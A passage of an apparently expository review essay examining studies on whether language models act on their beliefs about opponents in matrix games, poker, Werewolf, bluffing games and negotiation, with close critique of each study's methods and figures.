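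Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each model would have earned in 1,000 matrix games by best-responding to its decoded belief. In about 95 percent of games, it would have earned more than it did with its own play. This figure makes the models' play look worse than it is, because the best response was compared with the probabilities the model gave each action. A model that gave the better action a probability of 99 percent would still count as earning less than the best response.

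Llama's play closed 34.4 percent of the payoff gap between random choice and the best possible play, roughly what a player would achieve by choosing the better action two times in three. Best-responding to its decoded belief would have closed 96.2 percent of the remaining gap. Best-responding to the verbal reports would also have raised payoffs.

But much of this loss is unrelated to beliefs. The researchers drew every payoff independently at random, so in half of such games one action has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. In their sample prompt, B yields 9.6 instead of 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the opponent plays B, so even a player who never thought about the opponent should choose B.

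Llama also preferred the action labeled A, even when the researchers listed B first. When A was the best response, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was the best response, the probability Llama gave it was much lower and varied widely. Some apparent failures to use beliefs are therefore simpler failures to compare payoffs, or result from a habit of choosing one label.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

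A model may not use all the information in its hidden state. To test whether it does, Sobotka and colleagues pushed the hidden state in the direction that the probe associated with a different belief, a technique called steering. If the model relied on that direction, its choices should have shifted toward those it makes when the different belief is true. In the matrix games this happened in around 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. In poker, steering gpt-oss did no better than chance.

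A sceptic could argue that the effect is weak because the probe captures only part of the representation of the opponent that the model uses to choose. In that case, the experiment would not show a model ignoring its own belief.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that this would only explain how the gap arises. Each later part of the network begins by computing weighted sums of the hidden state, so it can read anything a linear probe can. The payoff comparison also involves no steering, and it gives the same result for beliefs the models themselves reported.

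The reply shows that the models failed to use helpful information, but not that they formed a belief and then disregarded it. Calling the information "within reach" is also generous, because the probe learned its weights from about 2,600 games with known answers, and the model had no such training. In the payoff test, the decoded belief is close to a tally of moves, which anyone could compute from the prompt. The result for verbal reports is better evidence of a gap between belief and action, because there the model stated the belief itself.

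Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices a great deal and reduced their bias towards the letter A, but it did not consistently improve payoffs. Riemer and colleagues found much the same when they gave models correct predictions. Even when given the belief, a model that answers immediately still has to use it to compare payoffs.

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested whether the actions of three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters matched their stated beliefs in five games, including poker and dice games. At every decision, the models first chose an action and then, in a separate prompt, stated what they believed about the opponent's hidden cards or position. The action was a best response to the stated belief 39 to 53 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 percent expected by chance.

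In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where good play requires varying one's actions, the model acted the same way whatever the situation. Even where actions did vary with the situation, their agreement with stated beliefs was only 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen and 17 for Mistral, and it was 4 points below chance for OLMo. Kingston and colleagues point out that a mismatch could mean either that a model ignores its stated belief or that it acts on a different belief it hasn't stated.

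#### Newer models

The evidence so far comes mostly from older or smaller models that answered without reasoning. Sobotka and colleagues repeated some of their tests on GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, and on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning. They had no access to these models' hidden states, so they used only verbal reports.

The gap between GPT-5.4 mini's stated beliefs and its choices nearly closed in games with two actions. Best-responding to its stated belief would have raised its payoff in 8.5 percent of trials with two actions and 28.1 percent with three. The model thus had more difficulty when it had more options to compare, even though it still faced only one opponent.

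The two reasoning models stated more accurate beliefs in almost every test and mostly lacked the preference for particular letters. Their accuracy rose when they had to combine two inferences, perhaps because the extra information about red and blue rounds made the opponents easier to tell apart. They also came to under-react to evidence as games went on, but more gradually. The researchers reported the payoff comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini, so they did not measure how much GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 lose by failing to act on their beliefs.

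### When acting is hard in itself

In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), agents move around a simulated house, handle objects and coordinate with partners, rather than just choosing between A and B. Each agent can enter only some rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, but only its partner can reach that cabinet. The agents succeed if everything ends up in the right place or state. Afterwards, they answer questions such as whether another agent thinks the fridge is open.

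Seven models each attempted a set of hard tasks three times. No model completed any task in all three attempts, but on average the models answered 45.0 percent of the belief questions correctly.

These two figures use different standards. The 45.0 percent for belief questions is an average over single attempts, and by that measure the models completed 5.2 percent of the tasks. If all three attempts have to succeed, the models score 16.4 percent on the belief questions and 0 percent on the tasks. The gap is large by either standard, but the 0 percent is unsurprising given the 5.2 percent, because a model that succeeds one time in 20 will very rarely succeed three times in a row.

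On the standard tasks, there is no overall gap. The table shows average success per attempt, in percent.

| Model | Standard: task completed | Standard: belief questions | Hard: task completed | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
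| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Mean | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

Both Gemini models acted better than they reported. (Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 had incomplete runs, and the researchers counted missing attempts as failures. Without these three, the standard means are 27.9 for tasks and 26.7 for questions.)

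The belief questions were evidently easier on the hard tasks, where scores on those questions more than doubled. The tasks themselves were harder partly by design. An AI agent wrote them from examples, and current models had failed 90 percent of those examples, compared with 80 percent for the standard set. Selecting for failures of action will tend to produce a gap between action and belief, whatever causes the failures.

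Juneja and colleagues tried to exclude tasks that were too hard to carry out by first running each one with all private information revealed to every agent, and rejecting it if the agents failed. Without this check, 51 percent of the tasks would have been physically impossible. But agents who know everything don't need to tell each other anything. In the real test, they have a limited number of messages and must decide what to send, to whom and in what order. Passing the check therefore shows that the agents can move the objects, but they may still be unable to plan the communication.

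The researchers examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to breakdowns in coordinating who knew what. In some, an agent sent a crucial fact only after its partners had acted on a wrong guess. In others, it used scarce messages on a partner it couldn't reach, or asked a partner to work in a room that partner couldn't enter. An agent could make any of these mistakes through poor planning, even if it understood what its partners knew. Failures also occurred at every depth of nested knowledge tested.

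*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) is weaker evidence for a similar gap, despite its title. One agent knew which of two boxes held a reward and tried to guide or mislead another through movement, gaze, facial expressions and speech. It was prompted either to ignore the other agent's beliefs or to take them into account. The choice of instruction made no reliable difference to behaviour in 11 models that process images and text, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

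Most of the models did not produce gestures or movements that pointed consistently in any direction. When a model did, the second agent usually failed to follow them, and many models favoured one box. The scores measure only behaviour, so they can't show that the models had the right beliefs and failed to use them. Models that have trouble steering a body towards a box would fail this test even if they had a theory of mind.

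### When belief and action agree

In the number games where the prompt stated the opponent's level, Zhang and Sarkar found that models' choices nearly always fitted the beliefs in their reasoning. These games differed from the tests that showed a gap between belief and action, because the model wrote the belief, the comparison of payoffs and the choice in a single chain of thought, so the choice could follow from what it had just written.

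Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that reasoning also brings a model's actions closer to its beliefs when no other player is involved. They had gpt-oss 20B find its way through a grid to a key, a locked door and a goal. The average gap between its actions and its decoded beliefs fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after, although the decoded beliefs about its position became less precise. Reasoning therefore seemed to improve the model's use of its information more than the information itself.

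The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers had to infer the model's goals from its choices. Before the model reasoned, their estimate of those goals predicted only 29.2 percent of its new choices, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four directions. If researchers estimate a model's goals poorly, the model can appear to be failing to pursue them. In a second experiment, Okcu and colleagues found clearer evidence that the written reasoning matters. When they inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's action followed the inserted text, while editing its hidden states had a limited effect.

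In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 play 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds each. In each round, the players scored 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the other player 0. To follow the model's beliefs and actions, the researchers interrupted its reasoning after each sentence and asked it what kind of opponent it faced and what it would do.

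Each opponent followed one of five fixed strategies. Tit-for-tat copies the model's previous move, and the grim strategy cooperates until the model defects, then defects forever. The table shows how the probabilities (in percent) of identifying the opponent and of choosing the best action changed between the start and end of the model's reasoning.

| Opponent | Identified correctly: before → after | Best action: before → after |
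|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.7 → 87.8 | 27.1 → 83.3 |
| Always defects | 90.6 → 96.0 | 34.2 → 93.6 |
| Random | 0.0 → 26.1 | 32.0 → 86.8 |
| Grim | 9.7 → 20.7 | 40.7 → 87.9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49.3 → 51.4 | 71.3 → 35.2 |

Against every opponent, the model's belief tended to change before its action did. When the opponent always cooperated or always defected, the belief typically settled within the first 40 percent of the reasoning, while the action settled only near the end. In most conditions, the model also made better choices in rounds where its beliefs were accurate. This is a correlation within one fairly small model, and something else in the reasoning could have improved both the beliefs and the choices.

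The results against the random and grim opponents show that a model can choose the best action without a correct belief about its opponent. The model seldom identified either opponent, but it tended to defect when unsure, and defection is the best response to random play. Defection is also the best response to the grim strategy once the model has defected, so the high score against grim includes rounds in which defection was best only because the model had mistakenly defected earlier.

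Reasoning made the model play worse against tit-for-tat. Each round had a 70 percent chance of being followed by another, so steady cooperation with tit-for-tat would earn 10 points on average, compared with 7.3 for constant defection. The model often defected anyway, tit-for-tat copied it, and the model concluded from the growing record of mutual defection that its opponent always defected. In 94.6 percent of the rounds where the model settled on the wrong opponent, it had named the right one earlier in its reasoning.

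In these rounds, the model's defection was consistent with its belief, so a closer link between belief and action would not have helped. The model had access to only the last ten rounds, and ten mutual defections are equally consistent with both opponents. Cooperating once would have distinguished them, and the model would have lost one point if the opponent always defected.

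## Does modelling an opponent's beliefs make models better at bluffing?

No study has yet shown that models that reason well about beliefs also bluff well, though we might expect this because a bluff works only if the opponent believes it. Researchers have counted bluffs, read agents' notes about their opponents and recorded who wins, but a model can do well on all three measures without reasoning deeply about beliefs.

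### A game of claims and challenges

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had seven language models play Strategic Claim, a two-player game of ten rounds. In each round, both players privately receive a random value from 1 to 6. Each then claims a value, which may be higher than the real one but not lower, and sets a threshold from 1 to 7. A player challenges whenever the opponent's claim is at or above the threshold, so a threshold of 7 means never challenging. The points for each round are as follows:

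- The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1.
- If a player challenges a bluff, the challenger gains 4 and the bluffer loses 4.
- If a player challenges a truthful claim, the challenger loses 2 and the other player gains 2.

Whether to challenge depends on *p*, the probability that the claim is a bluff. On average, a challenge earns

4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 2,

which is zero when *p* = 1/3. A player should challenge if bluffs are more common than that, and should let the claim pass if they are rarer.

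At equilibrium, players bluff just often enough to keep the opponent indifferent. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else tells the truth. The probability that a player holds a 6 and claims 6 is 1/6, and the probability that a player holds a 1 and claims 6 is 1/12, so a third of claims of 6 are bluffs. Two thirds of players who hold 3 or less bluff.

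The reward for bluffing is small, however, so even a good player has little reason to get the bluff rate exactly right. At this equilibrium, a player who holds a 1 and claims 6 gains 2.5 points on average from the comparison of claims and loses 2.25 to challenges, while telling the truth earns 0. Someone who never bluffed would therefore score 0.25 points less in a third of the rounds, which would lower the average payoff of 1.375 by about 6 percent.

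### How often models bluff

The models' bluff rates varied widely. When they held 3 or less, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 10.9 percent of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 29.1, DeepSeek V3 63.0, Gemini 2.5 Flash 71.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 73.2. (The other two models gave too few usable answers.)

Three of these rates are close to the equilibrium's two thirds, but the models bluffed with the wrong values. At equilibrium, a player always bluffs with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3. Haiku bluffed 50 percent of the time with a 1, 82 percent with a 2 and 88 percent with a 3.

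Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested whether strategy explained the models' choices better than habit. They estimated a single bluff rate for each model from 70 percent of its games and used it to predict the model's choices in the rest. This rate predicted them at least as well as every equilibrium-based alternative they tried. For Haiku and DeepSeek, whose own rates were close to two thirds, a constant rate of two thirds predicted choices as well as the estimated rate did.

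These models evidently did not follow the equilibrium, but they may have reasoned about their opponents in some other way. The fixed rate assigned Haiku's choices a typical probability of about 54 percent, hardly better than a coin toss, so most of the variation remains unexplained. Only one of the alternatives used the opponent's earlier thresholds, and its payoffs differed from those in the game. The test also left out the models' own thresholds, which depend on how often they expect the opponent to bluff.

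Bluff rates can't be used to rank models by depth of reasoning either. Suppose a level-0 player always tells the truth and never challenges. A level-1 player then claims 6 whatever it holds, because it expects no challenge. A level-2 player also claims 6, but challenges the opponent's 6, which is a bluff five times out of six. A level-3 player expects that challenge, so it has nothing to gain from bluffing. The bluff rate is therefore zero at level 0, at its maximum at levels 1 and 2, and zero again at level 3.

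A model's bluff rate can also depend on how the experimenter describes the game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had two models play against copies of themselves under three descriptions of the same rules and payoffs.

| Bluff rate with a value of 3 or less | Original description | Formal description | Payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9% | 67.4% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.8% | 58.9% | 57.7% |

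GPT-4o-mini bluffed least of all the models under the original description but more than Haiku under the other two. Its low rate under the original therefore doesn't reflect a limit on what it can work out. It is unclear what caused the difference, because the descriptions varied in more than tone. Only the original used the word "bluff", and only the other two showed the range of legal claims each round.

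#### Errors in the first version

In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, Pechon-Elkins and Chun reported that bluffing settled within 4 percent of an equilibrium rate of 0.340. They had derived that rate from payoffs the game did not use. The correct equilibrium rate for players holding 3 or less is two thirds.

The apparent agreement came largely from missing answers. Each model could produce at most 1,024 tokens per turn, and the reasoning models often used them all before answering. The software then silently recorded a claim of 1 and a threshold of 5. This happened in 99.5 percent of Kimi K2 Thinking's turns and 86 percent of GPT-5-mini's. A claim of 1 can never be a bluff, so these default moves lowered the average bluffing rate in the last two rounds to 0.344, compared with 0.515 among real answers.

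The same error undermined the study's most direct evidence on whether belief modelling helps with bluffing. The models also played a game in which a storyteller gives a clue to one of six scenes and predicts how confident a partner will be in their guess. In the first version, models with better ratings in this game had much worse ratings in Strategic Claim (a correlation of −0.95). Only four models gave enough real answers in both games, and their correlation is −0.36, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.96 to 0.85. With four models, the researchers' test could not have found any correlation significant. They withdrew the result, and the question remains open.

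The first version also wrongly reported a bluff rate of zero for both models under the reworded formal and payoffs-only descriptions, because the analysis looked for the moves in an empty field and counted the missing data as zero.

### Poker players with notebooks

In poker, an agent can learn an opponent's habits over many hands. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play 100 hands of Texas Hold'em per session. The agents could keep notes in a file between hands in half of the 20 sessions. Separately, they received advice on poker strategy in half of the sessions.

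Claude Sonnet then rated the notes on a six-level scale:

- Level 0: nothing about the opponent
- Level 1: a frequency, such as how often the opponent folds
- Level 2: a trait, such as "aggressive player"
- Level 3: a prediction about what the opponent will do in a given situation
- Level 4: a plan based on such a prediction
- Level 5: what the opponent thinks of the agent, such as "He knows I'm tight"

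Lin and Hou report that agents with memory reached levels 3 to 5, while those without it stayed at level 0 in every session. They conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for behaviour that resembles theory of mind.

Agents without memory scored 0 because the ratings came from memory files, which Lin and Hou had told these agents not to create. An agent could have thought carefully about its opponents during every hand and still scored 0. GPT-4o's ratings of a sample of the notes mostly matched Claude's, but this only shows that the two models interpreted the notes similarly.

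The scale doesn't measure nesting, either. Level 5 is first order by the standard of the story tests, because "He knows I'm tight" attributes a single belief to the opponent. Levels 1 to 4 need not involve the opponent's beliefs. An agent can record that an opponent usually folds to a large bet and profit from that without considering what the opponent thinks.

Lin and Hou also separated simple bluffs from those an agent made because its model of the opponent predicted a fold.

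| Condition | Hands with a simple bluff | Hands with a bluff based on an opponent model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and advice | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Memory only | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| Advice only | 14.0% | 0% |
| Neither | 19.8% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column, like the level-0 ratings, probably arose because these agents had no notes in which to record an opponent model. Agents with neither memory nor advice made simple bluffs more often than agents with memory alone, so agents evidently don't need a written opponent model to bluff.

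The evidence that the notes improved the agents' play is weak. Of 56 descriptions of opponents' tendencies, 31 pointed in the right direction, about what guessing would produce, although the more emphatic descriptions tended to be of players who stood out more. Agents with memory followed a standard chart of cautious opening moves 67 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for agents without it, which Lin and Hou interpret as exploiting particular opponents. But they acknowledge that the chart is too cautious for a table of three, so a player might depart from it for other reasons.

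The study also can't show that modelling opponents helps a player win chips, because all three players at a table had the same memory condition and one player's gain was another's loss. Lin and Hou instead compare the gap between the richest and poorest player, which was larger with memory, but not significantly. The average gap with memory and advice was 45,246 chips, more than the players' combined starting total of 30,000, so either they received more chips during play or the figure is wrong.

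A better experiment would seat agents with and without notes at the same table. To separate memory from belief reasoning, some agents could receive only a program's tally of how often each opponent folds, raises and calls. If these agents did as well as agents who wrote their own notes, the benefit would come from remembering past hands.

Memory can also make play worse. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report on a competition with 944 agents, describes one team's agent for Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles. The agent's win rate fell from 25 to 16.7 percent when the team added a memory-and-deduction component. It rose to 45 percent only after the team trained the model on a stronger model's play.

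### A player who wants to look guilty

In Werewolf, two secret werewolves kill a player each night, and by day everyone debates and votes on whom to exile. Villagers can play well by exiling whoever looks most suspicious, without thinking about anyone's motives. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester, who wins only if the others vote to exile them, in which case everyone else loses. The Jester tries to look like a werewolf, so exiling the most suspicious player can now make the villagers lose.

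Each game had six villagers, a doctor who sides with them, two werewolves and a Jester, all played by the same model. Across 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, the Jester won 55 percent, the villagers 37 percent and the werewolves 8 percent.

Mittal then replaced the Jester with another villager. GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 games without a Jester, but 35 percent of games with one. (Elsewhere Mittal gives 28 percent for what appears to be the same condition, but the difference is large either way.) Mittal interprets the lower win rate with a Jester as a failure of multi-hop theory of mind, the ability to act on a cue whose meaning depends on a hidden third player's incentives.

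For the villagers, a simpler explanation is that they couldn't tell the Jester from a werewolf. If they always narrowed the suspects to the two werewolves and the Jester, then exiled those three in random order, they would remove both werewolves before the Jester a third of the time. This is close to 35 percent, although the match is partly luck because the calculation ignores that werewolves sometimes kill the Jester at night. The villagers won six of GPT-4.1's 20 main games, all after the werewolves had killed the Jester, so they never won by steering their votes away from a living Jester.

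Deeper reasoning may not have helped the villagers. Mittal had DeepSeek-V3.1 read transcripts of finished games and name each player's role. It identified the Jester 25.1 percent of the time, no better than guessing among four roles. Another reader might have found clues that DeepSeek missed, but if the transcripts contain none, the villagers can't identify the Jester no matter how many levels of belief they reason about.

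#### Why did the werewolves vote for the Jester?

The werewolves lose immediately if the Jester is voted out. They know each other, so a highly suspicious player outside their team is probably the Jester. Yet in 60 to 70 percent of GPT-4.1's main games, at least one werewolf voted for the Jester on the first day.

Failing to reason about beliefs is only one possible explanation for the mistake. The werewolves' prompt included an instruction not to vote for anyone who acted too suspicious, because that player might be the Jester. They could have avoided the mistake by following this instruction, without thinking about what anyone believed. But the prompt also included an instruction to blend in and behave like villagers, which might have led them to join the majority. A werewolf might also have planned badly, protecting its cover without noticing that the vote would end the game.

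Mittal argues that the control games rule out poor instruction-following and weak strategy, because the same model won every game without a Jester. But those games had no Jester rule to ignore and no vote that could make a third side win. A model that ignored the rule would also win without a Jester and lose with one.

On the first day, 60 percent of GPT-4.1's werewolves voted for the Jester, compared with 13 percent on the second day and none on the third. Mittal takes this to mean that the werewolves recognised their mistake, but the votes may have stopped because there was usually no Jester left to vote for. All 13 of the Jester's wins in these games came on the first day, and in six of the other seven games the werewolves killed the Jester at night.

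Mittal also classes these night kills as self-sabotage, which is doubtful because the prompt explicitly allowed them and a dead Jester can't win. The werewolves gave up a chance to kill a villager, so whether the kills were mistakes depends on how likely the Jester was to win.

A more direct test would be to ask each werewolf, just before the vote, who the Jester probably is and what would happen if that player were exiled. A werewolf that answered the first question wrongly would have misjudged the players. One that answered only the second wrongly would have misunderstood the rule, and one that answered both correctly but still voted for the Jester would have failed to act on what it knew.

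#### Did deeper lessons help the Jester?

In half of the main games, the model wrote lessons after each game for the next Jester to read. Mittal classed 15.4 percent of DeepSeek's lessons as third order, compared with 4.8 percent of GPT-4.1's and none of Llama's. DeepSeek's Jester won 70 percent of its games with the lessons and 30 percent without them. Llama's win rate rose from 40 to 60 percent with the lessons, while GPT-4.1's fell from 70 to 60 percent.

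This is weak evidence of a link between depth and successful deception. Mittal assigned the orders by matching keywords. A typical "third-order" lesson advises the Jester to appear wolf-like without appearing to side with the villagers, which concerns only what others think of the Jester. When two language models classified the same lessons, their labels agreed with the keyword labels no better than chance, although they gave the same ranking of the three models.

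The pattern of wins does not fit well either. DeepSeek's Jester won four of its first five games with the lessons and three of the last five, so it did not improve as lessons accumulated. When Mittal assigned roles at random in a larger set of games, GPT-4.1's Jester also won more often with lessons, in 93 percent of games instead of 62.5 percent. That gain is not far below DeepSeek's, even though few of GPT-4.1's lessons in the main games counted as third order.

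### Winning with the wrong belief

Winning a game doesn't show that a model's stated beliefs during it were right. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested this in Regent Chess, where a player wins by capturing whichever piece secretly holds the opponent's royal status. From their fourth turn, players can secretly move that status to another piece, and they can do so again 15 moves later. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was, which Joshi could check against the game's log.

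Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures after estimating at least a 50 percent chance that the piece was royal, but only one of those pieces was. If its estimates had been well calibrated, at least half would have been royal. Other models did better in smaller samples, with 2 correct out of 14 for GPT-5 mini, 7 out of 24 for Gemini 3 Flash and 4 out of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These results show overconfidence, but they are not good evidence of shallow belief reasoning. The opponent was a fixed program that moved its royal status at almost random times. None of the predictors Joshi tried, including one with access to the game's internal state, reliably beat a uniform guess once the status could move. Even a good reasoner would have been unsure, and should have reported low probabilities.

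Flash-Lite's captures often had little to do with its stated beliefs. In 67 of the 91 captures where it had named at least two candidates for the royal piece, it took a piece it had not named. In one game, it gave one square a 70 percent chance of holding the royal piece, another 20 percent, and a third none. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won, because that piece was royal.

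### What can a bluff show about belief depth?

A win is also hard to interpret because it depends on how easily the other players are fooled. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured this in Werewolf with 40 configurations of open models. A model playing a villager rated how likely two players were to be werewolves, on a scale from −3 to 3. It then read a message in which one of them cast suspicion on the other, and reported how its beliefs had changed.

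When the model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the target rose about equally whether the accuser was secretly on the werewolves' side (0.96 points) or a villager (0.94 points). The model's response may have been reasonable, because it didn't know the accuser's role and accusations from trusted players are often useful evidence. But the result means a werewolf who has gained someone's trust can mislead them with a plain accusation, without working out several layers of belief.

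When a werewolf they already distrusted accused another player, the largest models became slightly less suspicious of the target, by 0.12 points, and more suspicious of the accuser, by 0.47. Whether a lie works can therefore depend on who hears it and what they already thought of the speaker.

Opponents also make mistakes unrelated to deception. In the final stage of the *MINDGAMES* competition, half of the Secret Mafia games contained at least one invalid move, so agents could rise in the rankings partly because others broke the rules. One team's agent won 88 to 96 percent of its games as mafia, the deceiving role, but as a villager it won 16 percent before improvements and 60 percent after. High win rates as a deceiver may reflect the difficulty of playing a villager more than skill at bluffing.

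A more useful measure is whether a model changes its bluff when only the opponent's beliefs change. Strategic Claim could test this. Suppose a player holds a 1 and the experimenter truthfully tells the player what the opponent believes. If the opponent responds sensibly to those beliefs, the best claims are as follows.

| What the opponent believes | What the opponent does | What the player should claim |
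|---|---|---|
| The player holds a 6 | Does not challenge | 6 |
| The player holds a 1 | Challenges any higher claim | 1 |
| The player expects every claim to pass unchallenged | Expects a false 6 and challenges it | Anything but 6 |
| The player expects a challenge to every claim | Expects the truth and does not challenge | 6 |

The first two rows require a first-order belief about the opponent, and the last two require a second-order belief. The player's value and the payoffs are the same throughout, so a model that bluffs out of habit would bluff equally often in every row. None of these studies varied the opponent's beliefs in this way.

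## Does deeper belief modelling help in negotiation?

In simulations with simple programs, deeper belief modelling helps only when the other side also reasons about minds. The evidence on language models is limited and mostly concerns first-order beliefs about what the other side wants. So far, having this information has not reliably led to better terms for the models.

Belief reasoning and strategic depth are both hard to measure in negotiation. A negotiator usually doesn't know what the other side values or when it would walk away, whereas players in a beauty contest know the payoffs. Offers give some evidence, since someone who asks for firewood probably wants it, but they may only want to give that impression. Negotiators can increase the total gain by trading things they value differently, but each wants most of that gain. A good deal may come from reasoning well about a partner, but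 it may also come from stubbornness, a favourable opening price or a partner who is eager to please.

### An offer that fits two levels

An experimenter may not be able to tell from an offer how deeply a player reasoned, even if they know what a level-0 player would do. Zhang and Sarkar show this with a one-shot version of the item-division game that Zhang and colleagues used to test K-Level Reasoning. Two players each claim a bundle from a pool of items, *q*. If the pool covers both claims, each player gets what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing. Every item is worth something to both players.

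If a level-0 player claims the bundle *s*, a level-1 player does best by claiming everything left, *q* − *s*. A level-2 player expects that claim and claims what it leaves, *q* − (*q* − *s*) = *s*. With three peppers, two cherries and two strawberries in the pool, the claims might be as follows.

| Level | Expects the other to claim | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 peppers, 1 cherry |
| 1 | 2 peppers, 1 cherry | 1 pepper, 1 cherry, 2 strawberries |
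| 2 | 1 pepper, 1 cherry, 2 strawberries | 2 peppers, 1 cherry |
| 3 | 2 peppers, 1 cherry | 1 pepper, 1 cherry, 2 strawberries |

Players at all even levels make the same claim, as do players at all odd levels, regardless of *s* and how much each player values each item. A longer exchange of offers might reveal more. But GPT-4's wins with K-Level Reasoning show only that it got the more valuable share, not how many steps of reasoning it used.

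### Programs with hidden goals

Researchers can avoid this problem by building the depth into the players. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) did this in *Negotiating with other minds*, using programs that played Colored Trails. Two players start at the centre of a board of 25 coloured tiles. Each has four coloured chips and a secret goal at least three steps away, and must hand in a chip of the matching colour to step onto a tile.

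Before moving, the players negotiate over chips. One proposes a trade, and the other accepts, makes a counteroffer or walks away. Each player earns 100 points per step towards the goal, 500 more for reaching it and 50 per unused chip, and loses one point for every round of negotiation. The programs had different orders of theory of mind:

- A zero-order program learns which offers partners tend to accept, without representing anyone's goals.
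- A first-order program also infers the partner's goal from its offers. If the partner asks for a black chip, its route probably crosses a black tile.
- A second-order program also considers what its own offers tell the partner about its goal. It can choose an offer that makes the goal clear or one that disguises it.

Each program also had a learning speed between 0 and 1, which set how much it adjusted to its partner's behaviour. A zero-order program with a speed of 0 repeated the same offer until its partner proposed something acceptable. Each pairing played 10 runs of 1,000 games.

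| Pairing | Who did better |
|---|---|
| Zero-order and zero-order | Usually the slower learner; no deal if neither adjusts |
| First-order and zero-order | The zero-order program |
| Second-order and zero-order | The zero-order program, as above |
| First-order and first-order | Usually the slower learner |
| Second-order and first-order | Usually the second-order program |
| Second-order and second-order | About equal |

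Adding first-order belief modelling made deals possible, but most of the benefit went to the partner. A zero-order program kept repeating its demand, and the first-order program, which could work out a trade that suited both, gave way. However, when a first-order program moved first and had a learning speed of 0.4 or less, it withdrew without making an offer. It modelled its partner as equally slow to adjust, so it expected bargaining to lose it more than it gained.

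Adding a second order of belief modelling increased the negotiator's share against a first-order partner, whoever moved first. It gave no further gain against a zero-order partner, presumably because signals are useless if the partner doesn't interpret them.

The largest total gain came from two zero-order programs with learning speeds of about 0.2, not from programs that reasoned more deeply. Together they gained more than 400 points in an average of 4.4 rounds. But each could gain by becoming more stubborn, and if both did so, negotiations collapsed. For two second-order programs, however, the learning speed that was best for each one also gave the pair its largest total gain.

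#### Where the returns stop

*Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) tested programs with up to fourth-order theory of mind in a different version of the game. Two rivals each made a single offer to a third player, who took the better one. All goals were public, so the rivals had to predict each other's offers rather than discover hidden preferences. Second- and third-order reasoning brought further gains when the rival also used theory of mind, but fourth-order reasoning added nothing.

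First-order reasoning helped more when the setup changed between games. Against a zero-order rival, it raised the average gain from 14.8 to 16.8 points when the board and goals stayed the same, and from 0 to 22.0 points when everything changed each time.

The second increase is large partly because the zero-order program was weak. It treated every board as new, never learned what the third player would accept, and kept asking for all the chips. In the 2015 study, the board also changed every game, but the zero-order program grouped offers by how many chips changed hands and bargained successfully. A simple rule of thumb can therefore replace some of what theory of mind provides.

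#### People against the programs

For the 2015 study, 27 students also played 24 games each, eight against each order of program. They knew they would face different "clients" but not that the clients reasoned differently. A third-order program then compared the students' offers with those that programs of each order would have made. The offers looked more like second-order reasoning when the partner was a second-order program, and de Weerd and colleagues conclude that a sophisticated partner encourages people to reason more deeply. (De Weerd, Broers and Verbrugge (2015), in *Savvy software agents can encourage the use of second-order theory of mind*, report the same 27 students, so the two papers are not independent evidence.)

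The students may simply have been responding to tougher bargaining. Second-order programs tend to open with offers that favour themselves. A student who did the same in response could look like a second-order reasoner without thinking about anyone's beliefs.

The students' scores also differed from the pattern in the simulations. On average, they scored 60 points more than the zero-order program, 50 points less than the first-order program, and about the same as the second-order program. In the simulations, zero-order programs did better than partners that used theory of mind, and second-order programs usually beat first-order ones. The comparison is rough, though, because the students played specially selected games with at most six offers.

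### Following other people's negotiations

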